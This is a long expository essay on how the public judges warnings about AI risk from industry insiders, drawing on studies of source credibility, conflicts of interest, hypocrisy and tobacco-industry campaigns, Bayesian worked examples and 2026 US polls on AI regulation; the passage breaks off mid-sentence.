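| Who might face the suspicion | A researcher who joined an AI company because she expected AI to transform the world | A chief executive who asks senators for rules that only large companies could afford to follow |
| What listeners may conclude | She means it, but she is wrong | He doesn't mean it |
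| What might help | The same warning from someone with a very different background | The same warning to an audience that doesn't want to hear it, such as investors |

Audiences may suspect an AI insider of trying to please an employer and of being influenced by colleagues who expect AI to be extremely powerful. Leaving the company reduces only the first suspicion, because a former researcher still learned about AI among those colleagues.

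The psychologist Harold Kelley had already proposed two principles that explain these results. Under his discounting principle, people are less likely to think a statement reflects the facts when they can see another reason for it, such as the speaker's job. His augmentation principle holds that they are more likely to think so when the speaker had a reason to say the opposite.

Wood lists nine earlier experiments in which messengers who defied expectations generally seemed more honest and expert, and were more persuasive, than those who confirmed them. But in a 1968 experiment, a messenger who said what people expected lost a little credibility and was still just as persuasive as one about whom they had no expectations. Suspicion may therefore hurt a messenger's credibility more than the message's persuasiveness, as sounding angry or upset also seems to do.

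Wood also argued that there is probably a limit to what an unexpected messenger can achieve. If a claim is very far from what listeners already believe, they may not accept that the facts led the messenger to it, and may look for another explanation. A warning about extinction is such a claim for people who find the idea absurd. An executive who speaks against her own interest might therefore gain more credibility by warning about fraud or job losses than by warning about extinction.

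### When a warning looks like an advertisement

Listeners can also suspect that a warning is a sales technique. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, proposed that people learn how persuaders work and use this knowledge to cope with attempts to influence them. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe persuasion knowledge as familiarity with common marketing tactics, together with assumptions about marketers' goals in using them.

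Chen Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)* explains that people combine what they know about persuasion with what they know about the persuader and the topic. When they know little about the topic, they rely more on their knowledge of persuasion. Most people can't judge whether an advanced AI system could escape human control, but they have seen thousands of advertisements, so they may judge an executive's warning mainly by whether it resembles an advertisement.

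Friestad and Wright's change-of-meaning principle holds that people interpret a message differently once they recognise it as a persuasion tactic. Someone who gets a telemarketing call for the first time may believe that an offer ends tonight. After a few such calls, she takes the same claim only as a sign that the caller wants to rush her. A warning about AI could change its meaning in the same way. A listener might at first take "Our next model may be too dangerous to release" as a confession, and later as a boast about how powerful the model is.

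Commentators have suggested several ways AI companies could benefit from warning about AI. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), the podcast host and former technology executive Steve Dowling attributes the warnings partly to fundraising and partly to ego, though the article adds that they could simply be honest. Axios' *Expert survey* (2023) reports that many computer science professors at top US research universities suspect leading companies support regulation because smaller rivals would struggle to comply.

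Warnings can also hurt the messenger financially. According to Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have both softened their messages about AI and jobs as their companies prepare to sell shares to the public. If investors dislike alarming predictions, a warning at such a time should be more convincing because it could cost the company more, while a softer message gives listeners a reason to suspect reporting bias. Amodei blames the public's negative view of AI on "a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry.

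Marketing research mostly finds that recognising a sales tactic makes people more sceptical. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues pooled 61 papers on the effects of publishers disclosing that content is sponsored. Disclosure lowered the credibility of the content and people's opinion of the source and the brand, and increased resistance. According to *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), another meta-analysis, persuasion knowledge generally makes people evaluate marketers' actions less favourably, but results vary considerably between studies.

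Knowledge of persuasion tactics can increase trust as well as reduce it. In the four studies reported in *Beyond Skepticism*, people who drew on this knowledge found the message more credible. The same could happen with AI warnings. Most of this research concerns sellers who praise their products, whereas an executive who warns that a product might kill its customers is giving them a reason not to buy it. Someone who thinks carefully about the executive's tactics could therefore decide that the warning is more likely to be honest than a sales tactic.

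### Conflicts of interest in science

Studies show that disclosing a financial interest can greatly reduce the credibility of a scientist's work. In *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, Lacasse and Leo (2011) randomly assigned hospital clinicians to read one of two descriptions of a fictional antidepressant trial. In one, the lead researcher disclosed several conflicts of interest, and in the other he had none. Clinicians rated the trial 11 points less credible when he had conflicts (a drop of about 31%; 95% confidence interval 7 to 15 points). Their odds of recommending the drug were also about a sixth as high, although the confidence interval for that estimate is very wide.

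Attacks on a scientist's motives may also do more harm than attacks on their competence. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, participants changed their attitudes to a scientific claim when the scientist was accused of a conflict of interest, but not when the scientist was accused of sloppy work or poor education. This may be why critics of AI warnings so often talk about money. When a warning comes from the head of an AI company, critics can easily point out that he is trying to raise money, while his knowledge of AI is hard to dispute.

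The effect is much weaker when people have to notice the interest for themselves. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) asked 105 Australian students to read 16 short news articles. In each, a scientist made a claim and a critic called it debatable. Half the critics had a vested interest, such as a professor who worked for a maker of weight-loss pills, and half did not.

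Students trusted the scientist slightly more when the critic had a vested interest (6.32 versus 6.05 on a scale from 0 to 10, d = 0.15). The critic's expertise mattered more (d = 0.39). The paper's abstract describes an effect of vested interests on belief in the claims, not on trust, so the small difference in trust is uncertain. Participants in the two other experiments, 110 people recruited online and 105 members of the general public, mostly ignored vested interests.

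The two studies may differ because the clinicians read a list of conflicts of interest about a drug they might prescribe, while the students had to infer an interest from the name of an employer. The students answered only about two thirds of the questions about the articles correctly. In König and Jucks's study, the forum writer's employer also made little difference.

AI executives are more like the researcher with the list of conflicts of interest. People interview them because of the company they work for, and critics often point out what they stand to gain.

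### Does advocacy cost a messenger credibility?

Recommending a policy may also make a messenger seem to have an agenda. John Kotcher of George Mason University and his colleagues tested this in an experiment with 1,235 Americans, published in 2017. Participants read a short biography of Dave Wilson, a fictional scientist, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about climate change.

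The researchers wrote six versions of the post, according to Eos. The mildest only described recent evidence, such as the level of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Others discussed the pros and cons of several policies, called for action without saying what kind, or recommended a specific measure, such as limiting emissions from coal-fired power plants.

Wilson lost credibility only when he recommended building more nuclear power plants, and then only slightly. Kotcher and his colleagues suggest that people were reacting to that policy rather than to advocacy itself. One of them explains in The Conversation that conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything.

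If this result applies to AI, the trust that messengers lose by calling for a policy should depend on how divisive that policy is. A researcher who calls for independent safety standards, which most Americans support, would probably lose little trust. Calling for a pause in development would be riskier, because the public is split on it.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about AI insiders. Wilson had no obvious way to profit from limits on coal plants. He also promoted his interview in a single post, and the researchers did not test newspaper columns, rallies or partisan statements. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky told Eos that whether a credible scientist's statement changes people's minds is a separate question.

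### How far a warning should move a listener

The experiments agree that a messenger's interests matter, but they don't show how much a reasonable listener should care about them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a way to work this out:

P(dangerous | warning) / P(safe | warning) = [P(dangerous) / P(safe)] × [P(warns if dangerous) / P(warns if safe)]

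The left side is the posterior odds, which are the probability that AI is dangerous divided by the probability that it is safe, once someone has heard the warning. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, the same ratio before the warning. The second fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the warning if AI were dangerous divided by its probability if AI were safe.

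Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous, which is prior odds of 1 to 9. The table shows how her estimate changes when she hears a warning from different messengers. All the numbers are invented.

| Messenger | P(warns if dangerous) | P(warns if safe) | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loses by warning | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 | 57% |
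| Gains by warning | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 13% |
| Equally likely to be either | 0.65 | 0.275 | 2.4 | 21% |

A messenger who loses by warning will rarely warn if AI is safe, so the warning is strong evidence of danger. With a likelihood ratio of 12, it raises the odds from 1/9, a probability of 10%, to 12 × 1/9, or about 1.33, a probability of 57%. A messenger who gains by warning would quite often warn even if AI were safe, so the warning hardly changes the listener's mind. With a likelihood ratio of 1.4, it raises the odds to only 1.4 × 1/9, or about 0.16, a probability of 13%.

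The last row describes a listener who can't tell which kind of messenger she is hearing. She ends up at 21%, much closer to the suspicious reading (13%) than to the other (57%), because a messenger who gains by warning gives far more warnings.

To see why, suppose 2,000 messengers each discuss a technology that has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Half of them gain by warning and half lose. Among the 1,000 who gain, 70 warn about a dangerous technology and 450 about a safe one. Among the 1,000 who lose, 60 warn about a dangerous technology and 45 about a safe one.

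Of the 625 total warnings, 520 (83%) come from messengers who gain. The listener at first thought the two kinds of messenger were equally likely, but the warning itself is evidence that she is hearing the self-interested kind. Only 130 of the 625 warnings (21%) are about a dangerous technology.

Partial reassurance about the messenger's motives therefore doesn't help much. A listener who is 75% sure that the messenger loses by warning ends up at about 30%, and one who is 90% sure ends up at about 42%. To be as convincing as the messenger in the first row, an executive has to remove nearly all doubt about what she stands to gain.

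With these numbers, it would take eight independent warnings from messengers who stand to gain to move the listener as far as one warning from a messenger who stands to lose. Eight executives in the same industry would not be enough, because they share investors, employees and beliefs about AI, so their warnings aren't independent.

Knowledge bias and reporting bias both make a messenger more likely to warn about a technology that is safe. A sincere researcher with a slanted picture of AI will do so because she is mistaken, and an insincere executive will do so because he benefits. Listeners in the mayoral experiment could therefore think the lawyer was sincere and still not believe what he said.

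Even the best messenger can raise belief only so far when the listener starts out very doubtful. If she had initially thought the claim 1% likely instead of 10%, a warning from someone who loses by giving it would have raised her belief to only about 11%. This fits Wood's argument that an unexpected messenger helps less when the claim seems far-fetched.

According to the formula, suspicion should weaken a warning but not usually make it backfire. A warning lowers the listener's belief that AI is dangerous only if she thinks the messenger is more likely to give it when AI is safe than when it is dangerous. She might think this if she believes that companies invent a distant catastrophe when they have no real problem to report and go quiet when they find one. Otherwise, even a self-interested warning should raise her concern a little, which may help explain why people can distrust AI executives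 and still worry about what they say.

The formula may also explain why Engagious's focus groups responded better to a real incident than to warnings from executives. If a model's escape is public knowledge, people don't have to guess at Sam Altman's motives for talking about it, though they still have to trust whoever reports the incident.

Real listeners don't calculate likelihood ratios, and they may react more or less strongly than the formula recommends. The formula also accounts only for a person's estimate of the danger, although a listener who resents a company may not want to please its chief executive by agreeing.

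### Experiments on who delivers a message about AI

Brodeur and colleagues varied the content and the messenger in their experiment on AI's environmental impact. The positive text reported that AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8% by 2050. The negative text reported that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does. Some readers were told the facts came from scientific research, and others that they came from a news article. The wording was otherwise almost identical.

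Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group, which read nothing, averaged 8.5. The table shows how far each message moved the rating from that average.

| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Brodeur and colleagues found that the content of a message had a large effect but the messenger had almost none, including on views about policy. Of all the outcomes they measured, only people's preference for AI-enabled fridges depended significantly on the messenger, and with so many comparisons, that result could easily be due to chance.

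Even a large change in beliefs produced only a modest change in support for regulation. The negative messages raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by 5.4 points on another 200-point scale, from an average of about 42. The positive messages lowered it by 4.2 points, which was just short of statistical significance.

The experiment doesn't test financial self-interest, because neither messenger had any, so it doesn't show that people don't care who tells them about AI. A scientist and a journalist differ in how close they are to the evidence, and perhaps in their politics, but neither makes money if readers believe that AI saves energy. Each would probably report the same finding whether or not it suited AI companies. By Bayes' rule, readers should therefore update their beliefs by a similar amount whichever messenger they hear from, which is roughly what Brodeur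 and colleagues found.

None of the messengers was an AI company. If a company had delivered the positive text, it would have been advertising, and it would probably have persuaded people less than the scientist did. A company that admitted its products could use as much electricity as Ireland would have been speaking against its own interest and might have persuaded people more.

*How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) describes a representative US survey that randomly varied the content and source of messages to measure their effect on support for AI regulation. The messages covered racial bias in automated decisions, job losses to automation and the social effects of large language models.

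Studies that vary who delivers a message can show whether the messenger matters and whether opinion on AI is likely to split along political lines. But sources can differ in party, fame and expertise as well as financial interest, so a difference in how people respond to two sources would not by itself show that they were reacting to money. A test of self-interest has to keep these other traits the same or measure them.

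The closest existing test is *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026). In April 2026, Zhang randomly assigned 635 Chinese adults to read an invented Weibo post about a risk of AI, attributed to scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI. Half the posts described a visible risk and half an invisible one. Participants rated the information's credibility and their fear of AI, and reported their trust in AI before and after reading.

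Zhang has published the raw data, so anyone can check whether people find a warning more or less credible when an AI company gives it, but the sample is small for this. With 12 versions of the post, about 106 people saw each source, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.38 standard deviations between any two sources. Zhang's listed measures also don't include support for policy or the audience's view of the messenger's motives, so if the companies were less credible than the scientists, it would be hard to tell whether people thought the companies were greedy or just less knowledgeable.

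### Separating self-interest from expertise

A cleaner experiment would keep the messenger the same and vary only what she stands to gain or lose. Three groups would read the same warning from a research director at an AI company, followed by a call for mandatory safety tests. The first group would then learn that the tests would delay her company's next model by a year. The second would learn that the tests would cost her company little but put its smaller rivals out of business. The third would learn nothing about the consequences, and a control group would read an unrelated text.

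Participants could also supply the numbers for the Bayesian calculation. Before reading, they would estimate the probability that AI is dangerous. Afterwards they would estimate it again, and say how likely the director would have been to give this warning if AI were dangerous and if it were safe. Researchers could then compare how much people changed their estimates with how much their own answers implied they should have. If the second group hardly moved, the comparison would show whether it had good reason to ignore her or had dismissed her too quickly.

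Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations requires 394 people per group, or about 1,600 for all four groups, by the calculation Brodeur and colleagues used.

The researchers should also survey people again several weeks later. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, found that people discounted material from untrustworthy sources at first, but over time tended to stop connecting the material with its source, and their scepticism faded. Someone who dismisses an executive's warning as marketing today could be more worried about AI next month, after forgetting who gave the warning. If that happens with AI, surveys taken immediately after a warning will overstate how much the messenger's self-interest matters.

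## When conduct contradicts the warning

When an AI insider warns about the technology but keeps building it, listeners may doubt that she believes the warning. No published experiment appears to have tested how this contradiction affects responses to warnings about AI. The closest evidence comes from research on climate scientists who use a lot of energy, on everyday hypocrisy and on tobacco companies that ran campaigns against smoking.

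### Climate researchers with large carbon footprints

In two large online surveys, Shahzeen Attari of Indiana University and two colleagues found that Americans were more likely to follow a climate researcher's advice about saving energy when the researcher had a small carbon footprint (*IU research shows climate scientists are more credible when they practice what they preach*, Indiana University, 2016).

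Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, then tested whether the same thing happens to support for policies. They had 3,646 US adults read about a talk by a distinguished climate researcher, who advised his audience to use less energy and recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. An audience member then asked about his home energy use. Half the participants read that he had a modest home with a low energy bill, and half that he had a large home with a high one.

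On a credibility scale from −1 to 1, the thrifty researcher averaged 0.51 and the wasteful one 0.07, a gap of about 22% of the scale. Support for the recommended policy was about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale when the researcher was wasteful, a gap of only about 5% of the scale. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the gap was only 0.07 points and not significant.

The credibility gap is probably a little inflated. One of the six statements used to score credibility was that the researcher's behaviour was consistent with his advice, which mostly tests whether people had read the story. But that statement could account for at most 0.33 of the 0.44-point gap, so people must also have rated him lower on other things, such as his sincerity or the quality of his advice. The study also had no group that learned nothing about his home, so it's unclear how much the waste lowered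 his credibility and how much the thrift raised it.

People who found the researcher credible were far more likely to support the carbon tax he recommended. Of the 81 people who gave him the highest credibility scores, 69 supported the tax, while 26 of the 34 who gave him the lowest scores opposed it. This is weaker evidence than the randomized comparison, because people who already like a carbon tax may find anyone who recommends it more credible.

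Attari writes in Behavioral Scientist's *No One’s Perfect* that participants in the 2016 study penalised high energy use at home more than frequent flying, although flying contributes more to a typical researcher's footprint. People may excuse flying because it seems part of the job. If so, they might more easily forgive a safety researcher who needs access to an advanced AI model to study it than an executive who is hurrying to sell it.

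Attari and colleagues also tested whether a researcher could regain lost credibility, in an experiment with 1,772 people. A researcher who used to waste energy was about as credible as researchers with small footprints had been in the 2016 study, whether he had moved to a smaller house and installed solar panels or had only changed his light bulbs and thermostat settings. A token gesture might not restore an AI company's credibility in the same way, because participants were told as a fact that the researcher's footprint had shrunk, while the public usually has only a company's word that a new safety programme reduces the danger.

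### Why people resent hypocrites

The psychologist Jillian Jordan and her colleagues proposed in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017) that people resent hypocrites for sending a false signal. Someone who condemns cheating seems to be telling us that she doesn't cheat, and we feel duped when we find out that she does.

*We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes five online studies of hypocrisy. In the first, 619 people read about characters such as a runner whose team-mate used performance-enhancing drugs. They thought better of a character who condemned the behaviour, but only when they didn't know how that character behaved. Condemning a behaviour also improved a character's reputation more than denying having done it. In the third study, people felt more dislike for someone who condemned illegal music downloads and then downloaded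 music illegally than for someone who lied outright about downloading it.

The fourth study is the most relevant to AI. People judged "honest hypocrites", who condemned a behaviour but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves, no worse than people who behaved the same way without condemning anyone. The last study showed that the confession had to be about the condemned behaviour, because admitting to an unrelated but equally serious offence earned no forgiveness.

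An AI executive who says "I think this technology is dangerous, and my company is building it" resembles an honest hypocrite, since she gives no false impression of her own conduct. She would send a false signal if she implied that her company was the responsible one while it cut corners on testing. Admitting an unrelated fault, such as that its data centres use too much water, would not make up for that.

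A franker admission can backfire, though. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies, with 3,545 participants, comparing speakers who said that lying is never okay with speakers who said that it is sometimes okay. Both then told equivalent lies. Participants often judged the more flexible speakers more harshly, although very few participants believed that lying is always wrong. In the first five studies, the gap in moral judgments ranged from 0.34 to 0.71 standard deviations. Participants took the strict stance as a sign of future honesty even after the speaker had broken it.

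This seems to contradict Jordan's result, but the admissions differ. Jordan's honest hypocrites still said the behaviour was wrong and admitted to falling short. The flexible speakers in Huppert and colleagues' experiments said the behaviour was sometimes fine. An AI company that released a model before finishing its safety tests might therefore do better to say "We broke our rule" than "Rules like this have to be flexible". These results don't justify making absolute promises that a company doesn't expect to keep. The participants judged people over a single lie or a few, and a company that breaks the same promise every year may not get the same benefit of the doubt.

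### Advocates who act on their own advice

Hypocrisy can also weaken a message by making people doubt that the speaker believes it. Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues (2018), in *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods*, studied a campaign in Connecticut in which a volunteer in each town encouraged neighbours to install solar panels. About a third of the volunteers installed panels through the programme themselves. They recruited 62.8% more residents than the other volunteers, according to the published abstract, which covers 58 towns.

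The size of this effect is uncertain. In a near-final draft of the paper, which covered 56 towns, the figure was 38%. Volunteers who bought panels may also have been keener to begin with. To account for this, Kraft-Todd and colleagues used the fact that some volunteers' roofs were unsuitable for solar panels, which should be unrelated to how keen they were. They still found that a volunteer's own installation led to more installations in the town.

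They then ran online experiments to find out why. In the first, 200 people read an appeal from a volunteer who either had or hadn't installed panels. Their own willingness to install averaged 5.06 out of 7 when he had and 3.97 when he hadn't, a difference of 0.75 standard deviations.

In the second experiment, 399 people also learned what the volunteer had said about solar power when he didn't know anyone was listening. His private opinion mattered far more than his conduct. Willingness averaged 4.89 when he had no panels but privately believed in them, and only 2.46 when he had panels but privately thought them a bad deal. The effect of his conduct alone shrank to 0.25 standard deviations. People seem to use conduct mainly as a clue to what an advocate believes.

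When someone who warns about AI keeps building it, her conduct is an ambiguous clue to what she believes. Someone who thinks AI is harmless would keep building it, but so would someone who thinks it is dangerous and expects less careful rivals to build it anyway. Her conduct undermines her warning less if listeners think many developers hold the second view.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that an executive believes her own warning, and that 90% of executives who didn't believe it would keep building. If he thinks 60% of executives who did believe it would also keep building, seeing her do so lowers his estimate that she believes it to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9), or 40%. If he thinks only 10% of them would, his estimate falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9), or 10%. An executive therefore loses much less credibility if she can explain convincingly why a worried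 person would keep building.

Resigning is a clearer signal. With the first set of numbers, 40% of true believers resign and 10% of the others do, so a resignation raises the listener's estimate that the speaker is a true believer from 50% to 80%. It does not reduce a suspicion of knowledge bias.

### Tobacco companies that told teenagers not to smoke

Philip Morris, the cigarette maker, ran a US television campaign called "Think. Don't Smoke" from 1998 to 2002, in which role-model teenagers explained why they chose not to smoke. In 2000 the American Legacy Foundation, a non-profit, launched "truth", a national campaign that attacked the industry's marketing and its efforts to hide the health effects of smoking. Researchers could therefore compare an industry's warnings about its own product with warnings from its critics.

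Farrelly, Healton and colleagues (2002), in *Getting to the truth*, surveyed 12- to 17-year-olds by telephone before the "truth" campaign began and again ten months later. Those who had seen the tobacco industry's smoking prevention advertisements had more favourable attitudes to tobacco companies and were more likely to intend to smoke, according to Donovan (2006), in *Tobacco industry smoking prevention advertisements*. But teenagers already drawn to smoking may have remembered the advertisements better.

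Henriksen, Dauphinee and colleagues (2006), in *Industry sponsored anti-smoking ads and adolescent reactance*, avoided that problem by randomly assigning 832 students at a California high school to different sets of advertisements. Each student saw five, from Philip Morris or its competitor Lorillard, from the American Legacy Foundation, or from campaigns against drunk driving. The industry's advertisements did not change intentions to smoke, but they made students like tobacco companies more. Students rated these advertisements lower than the foundation's, so an unimpressive message can still improve its sponsor's image. But Henriksen and colleagues questioned students immediately afterwards, and the effect on attitudes may not have lasted.

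*Effect of televised, tobacco company-funded advertising* (Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues, 2006) examined actual smoking by combining television ratings from 75 media markets with school surveys of 103,172 students. The industry's advertisements for young people had little relation to smoking, but its advertisements for parents appeared harmful. Among students aged roughly 15 to 18, each extra viewing of the parent advertisements in the previous four months was associated with 12% higher odds of having smoked in the past month (95% confidence interval 4% to 19%) and with a lower perceived risk of harm.

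If 25% of students smoked, 12% higher odds would mean about 27% did. That is a surprisingly large difference for one advertisement. Some of it may reflect other differences between the markets, although Wakefield and colleagues adjusted for tobacco policies and other anti-smoking advertising. Their data are better evidence that the campaigns didn't work than that they caused smoking.

*The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009), which analysed data from 16,327 students followed for three years, also found mixed results. Among students who did not intend to smoke soon at the start, those who often saw the Philip Morris campaign had 76% higher odds of developing that intention than those who rarely saw it. For the "truth" campaign, the odds were 52% lower. But the Philip Morris campaign had no clear link with four other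 measures of intention or with starting to smoke, and it was associated with stronger anti-smoking attitudes among students at low risk.

Public relations seems to have been much of the purpose of tobacco companies' youth smoking prevention campaigns. McDaniel, Lown and Malone (2017), in *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, examined Philip Morris's internal documents and traced its interest in preventing youth smoking to concerns about regulation. *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents?* reports that the companies tracked media mentions and their corporate image but never checked whether the campaigns reduced smoking. The director of Philip Morris's prevention programmes admitted in court that the programmes aimed to delay smoking until age 18, according to HealthDay's *Big Tobacco's Anti-Smoking Ads Boost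 Teen Smoking*.

The advertisements also put responsibility on the smoker. In *Consider the Source*, a small study in Portland middle schools, nine in ten responses to Philip Morris advertisements placed responsibility for smoking mostly or entirely on the individual, and fewer than 4% placed it on tobacco companies. For advertisements by tobacco control groups, the figures were 71% and almost 15%.

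### "Drink responsibly" and "When the fun stops, stop"

Alcohol and gambling companies shift responsibility in a similar way. In 2014, Katherine Smith and her colleagues at Johns Hopkins University studied alcohol advertisements in American magazines and found that most told readers to drink responsibly but none explained what that meant. They did not study how the messages affected drinkers.

In Britain, the gambling industry promoted the slogan "When the fun stops, stop", at first with the word "fun" in larger letters than the rest. Philip Newall and his colleagues gave people online bets with and without the slogan and found no evidence that it reduced gambling. They didn't set out to measure the companies' image. The evidence that a warning can improve a seller's reputation without changing behaviour comes mainly from tobacco.

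### When admitting a flaw helps

Advertisers and trial lawyers have long believed that admitting a weakness can win trust. In 1999, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe pooled about a hundred studies of two-sided messages, which mention arguments against the speaker's position. Messages that raised an objection and answered it persuaded people more than messages that ignored it. Raising an objection without answering it generally made a message less persuasive, except in advertising, where it made the advertiser more credible but not more persuasive.

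When an AI executive mentions that her company is building the technology she fears, she raises an objection to her own warning. O'Keefe's results imply that she should then explain why the company keeps building it, and that her explanation must adequately answer the objection.

It also helps to disclose a damaging fact before critics do. In 1993 the psychologist Kipling Williams and his colleagues ran mock trials in which jurors learned such a fact from either the side it hurt or the opposing side. The fact did less harm when the side it hurt revealed it, and jurors found that side's lawyer more credible. Researchers call this "stealing thunder". In a later experiment the advantage disappeared when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the tactic was being used on them. Critics who call AI warnings a marketing ploy are doing much the same thing as that opposing lawyer, and they may be just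 as effective.

### Cost, conduct and responsibility

Three things seem to decide whether an admission earns trust that the messenger deserves:

- **Cost.** A lawyer who reveals a damaging fact gives the jury something to use against her client. Philip Morris gave up very little by telling children not to buy cigarettes that shops were already forbidden to sell them.
- **Conduct.** The climate researcher regained his credibility by using less energy. The tobacco companies continued to sell cigarettes.
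- **Responsibility.** Someone who admits to a fault accepts blame for it, while "drink responsibly" hands the problem to the customer.

No experiment has varied these separately, so they are a plausible reading of different studies rather than a tested theory. They also don't fully explain the tobacco results. Philip Morris's advertisements did badly on all three, yet students liked tobacco companies more after seeing them. A company can evidently improve its image with a warning that requires little sacrifice if the audience doesn't think hard about who is speaking.

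The table compares the tobacco campaigns with warnings from AI companies.

| Feature | Tobacco companies' youth campaigns | AI companies' warnings about catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence of harm | Scientists had proved it decades earlier | Experts disagree about a future event |
| Who has to act | Children and parents | Mainly governments and the companies themselves |
| Regulation | The companies wanted to avoid it | The companies often ask for it |
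| Sales | Continued | Continue |
| What the audience can check | Independent research on smoking | Much less, because companies keep their strongest models private |

The differences mostly favour AI companies. Teenagers could learn that smoking was harmful without Philip Morris, but an AI insider may know things about unreleased models that nobody outside the company does. Asking for binding rules also puts responsibility on the industry and can cost the company money. That makes it a better sign of sincerity than the "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign was, unless the rules would mainly hurt smaller rivals or the company lobbies against them once a legislature drafts them.

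However, the contradiction is sharper for AI. A climate researcher's home energy use has almost no effect on the climate, whereas an executive at a leading AI company is warning about a danger that her own company may create. Her contradiction is also harder to fix, because she could lose the company if she stopped developing AI, while the researcher can simply change his light bulbs.

If AI warnings work as the tobacco advertisements did, they could make people like AI companies more, which might not help the case for regulation. In the survey by Bullock and colleagues, people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support slowing AI down. A warning could therefore raise concern about AI while making the companies look responsible enough to handle it.

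## From concern to policy support

A warning can worry people without changing their views on policy. They may already support the policy, care more about other problems or doubt that the government could carry it out, and any effect of a single message may fade within weeks. There is evidence of all of these for AI in the US.

### What Americans already think

In a poll released on 30 September 2026, after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, Quinnipiac University found that 38% of US adults were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 35% were somewhat concerned. Asked about guardrails for AI systems, 74% said they were very important and 17% said they were somewhat important.

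When asked which concerned them more, 52% of respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. A warning about losing control of AI therefore describes the lesser worry for about half the country, although safety standards could address both.

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults interviewed in the last week of September thought AI was developing too fast, and 8% too slowly. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say too fast (76% vs. 54%), but the parties agreed on the aim of keeping AI under human control. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to do this. So some people who are comfortable with the pace also want that control.

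### Standards, slowdown or pause

Support falls as measures get stronger, but it also depends on which other options the poll offers. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for the pace of AI development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly concludes that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

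Other pollsters made people choose between two policies. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters, who chose between positions, most of which came with the strongest objection to them. The institute is an advocacy group and used opt-in web panels, so its exact figures deserve some caution. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) had people choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation.

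| Measure | Poll | Support | Main alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guardrails for AI | Quinnipiac University | 91% call them important | 7% do not |
| Independent safety standards, even if development slows | Quinnipiac University | 86% | 9% opposed |
| Mandatory safety standards | AI Policy Institute | 78% | 8% for no regulation |
| Mandatory safety standards | AI Policy Institute | 66% | 21% for a ban on systems more powerful than today's |
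| Strict regulation | Rutgers | 59% | 25% for minimal regulation |
| Stopping until safety can be evaluated | Quinnipiac University | 30% | 47% for slowing down |

Poll results vary most on the question of a pause. In a survey of 2,000 adults by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. In the *Politico* poll of September 2026, 48% agreed with an outright pause. The institute campaigns for a pause, which may have influenced the wording of its survey, but the answer options probably matter more. Someone who would accept a pause but prefers a slowdown counts as a supporter in the institute's survey and not in Quinnipiac's.

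In the survey by Bullock and colleagues, people distinguished little between measures when they rated each one separately. On a seven-point scale, average support was 4.79 for slowing AI down and 4.71 for banning some advanced forms of it, such as AI smarter than humans.

Some people also agree with whatever they read. Support for regulation that slows AI down averaged 4.90 in that survey. If everyone had answered consistently, opposition to the same regulation would have averaged 3.10, but it averaged 3.40. This small difference suggests that agree-or-disagree questions make strong measures look slightly more popular than they are.

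### Little room left to persuade

When 86% of people already support safety standards, even a persuasive message can't raise support much. Knowing how far one message moves people helps estimate the increase.

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy. All but a control group read an invented politician's statement on how automation and AI would affect the economy. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers. The optimistic version predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology, and a balanced version combined the two. Participants had to answer questions about the text correctly before going on, so they read it more closely than most people would read a politician's statement.

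In the control group, 64% said politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

Economists often divide an effect like this by the share of people who were still available to persuade:

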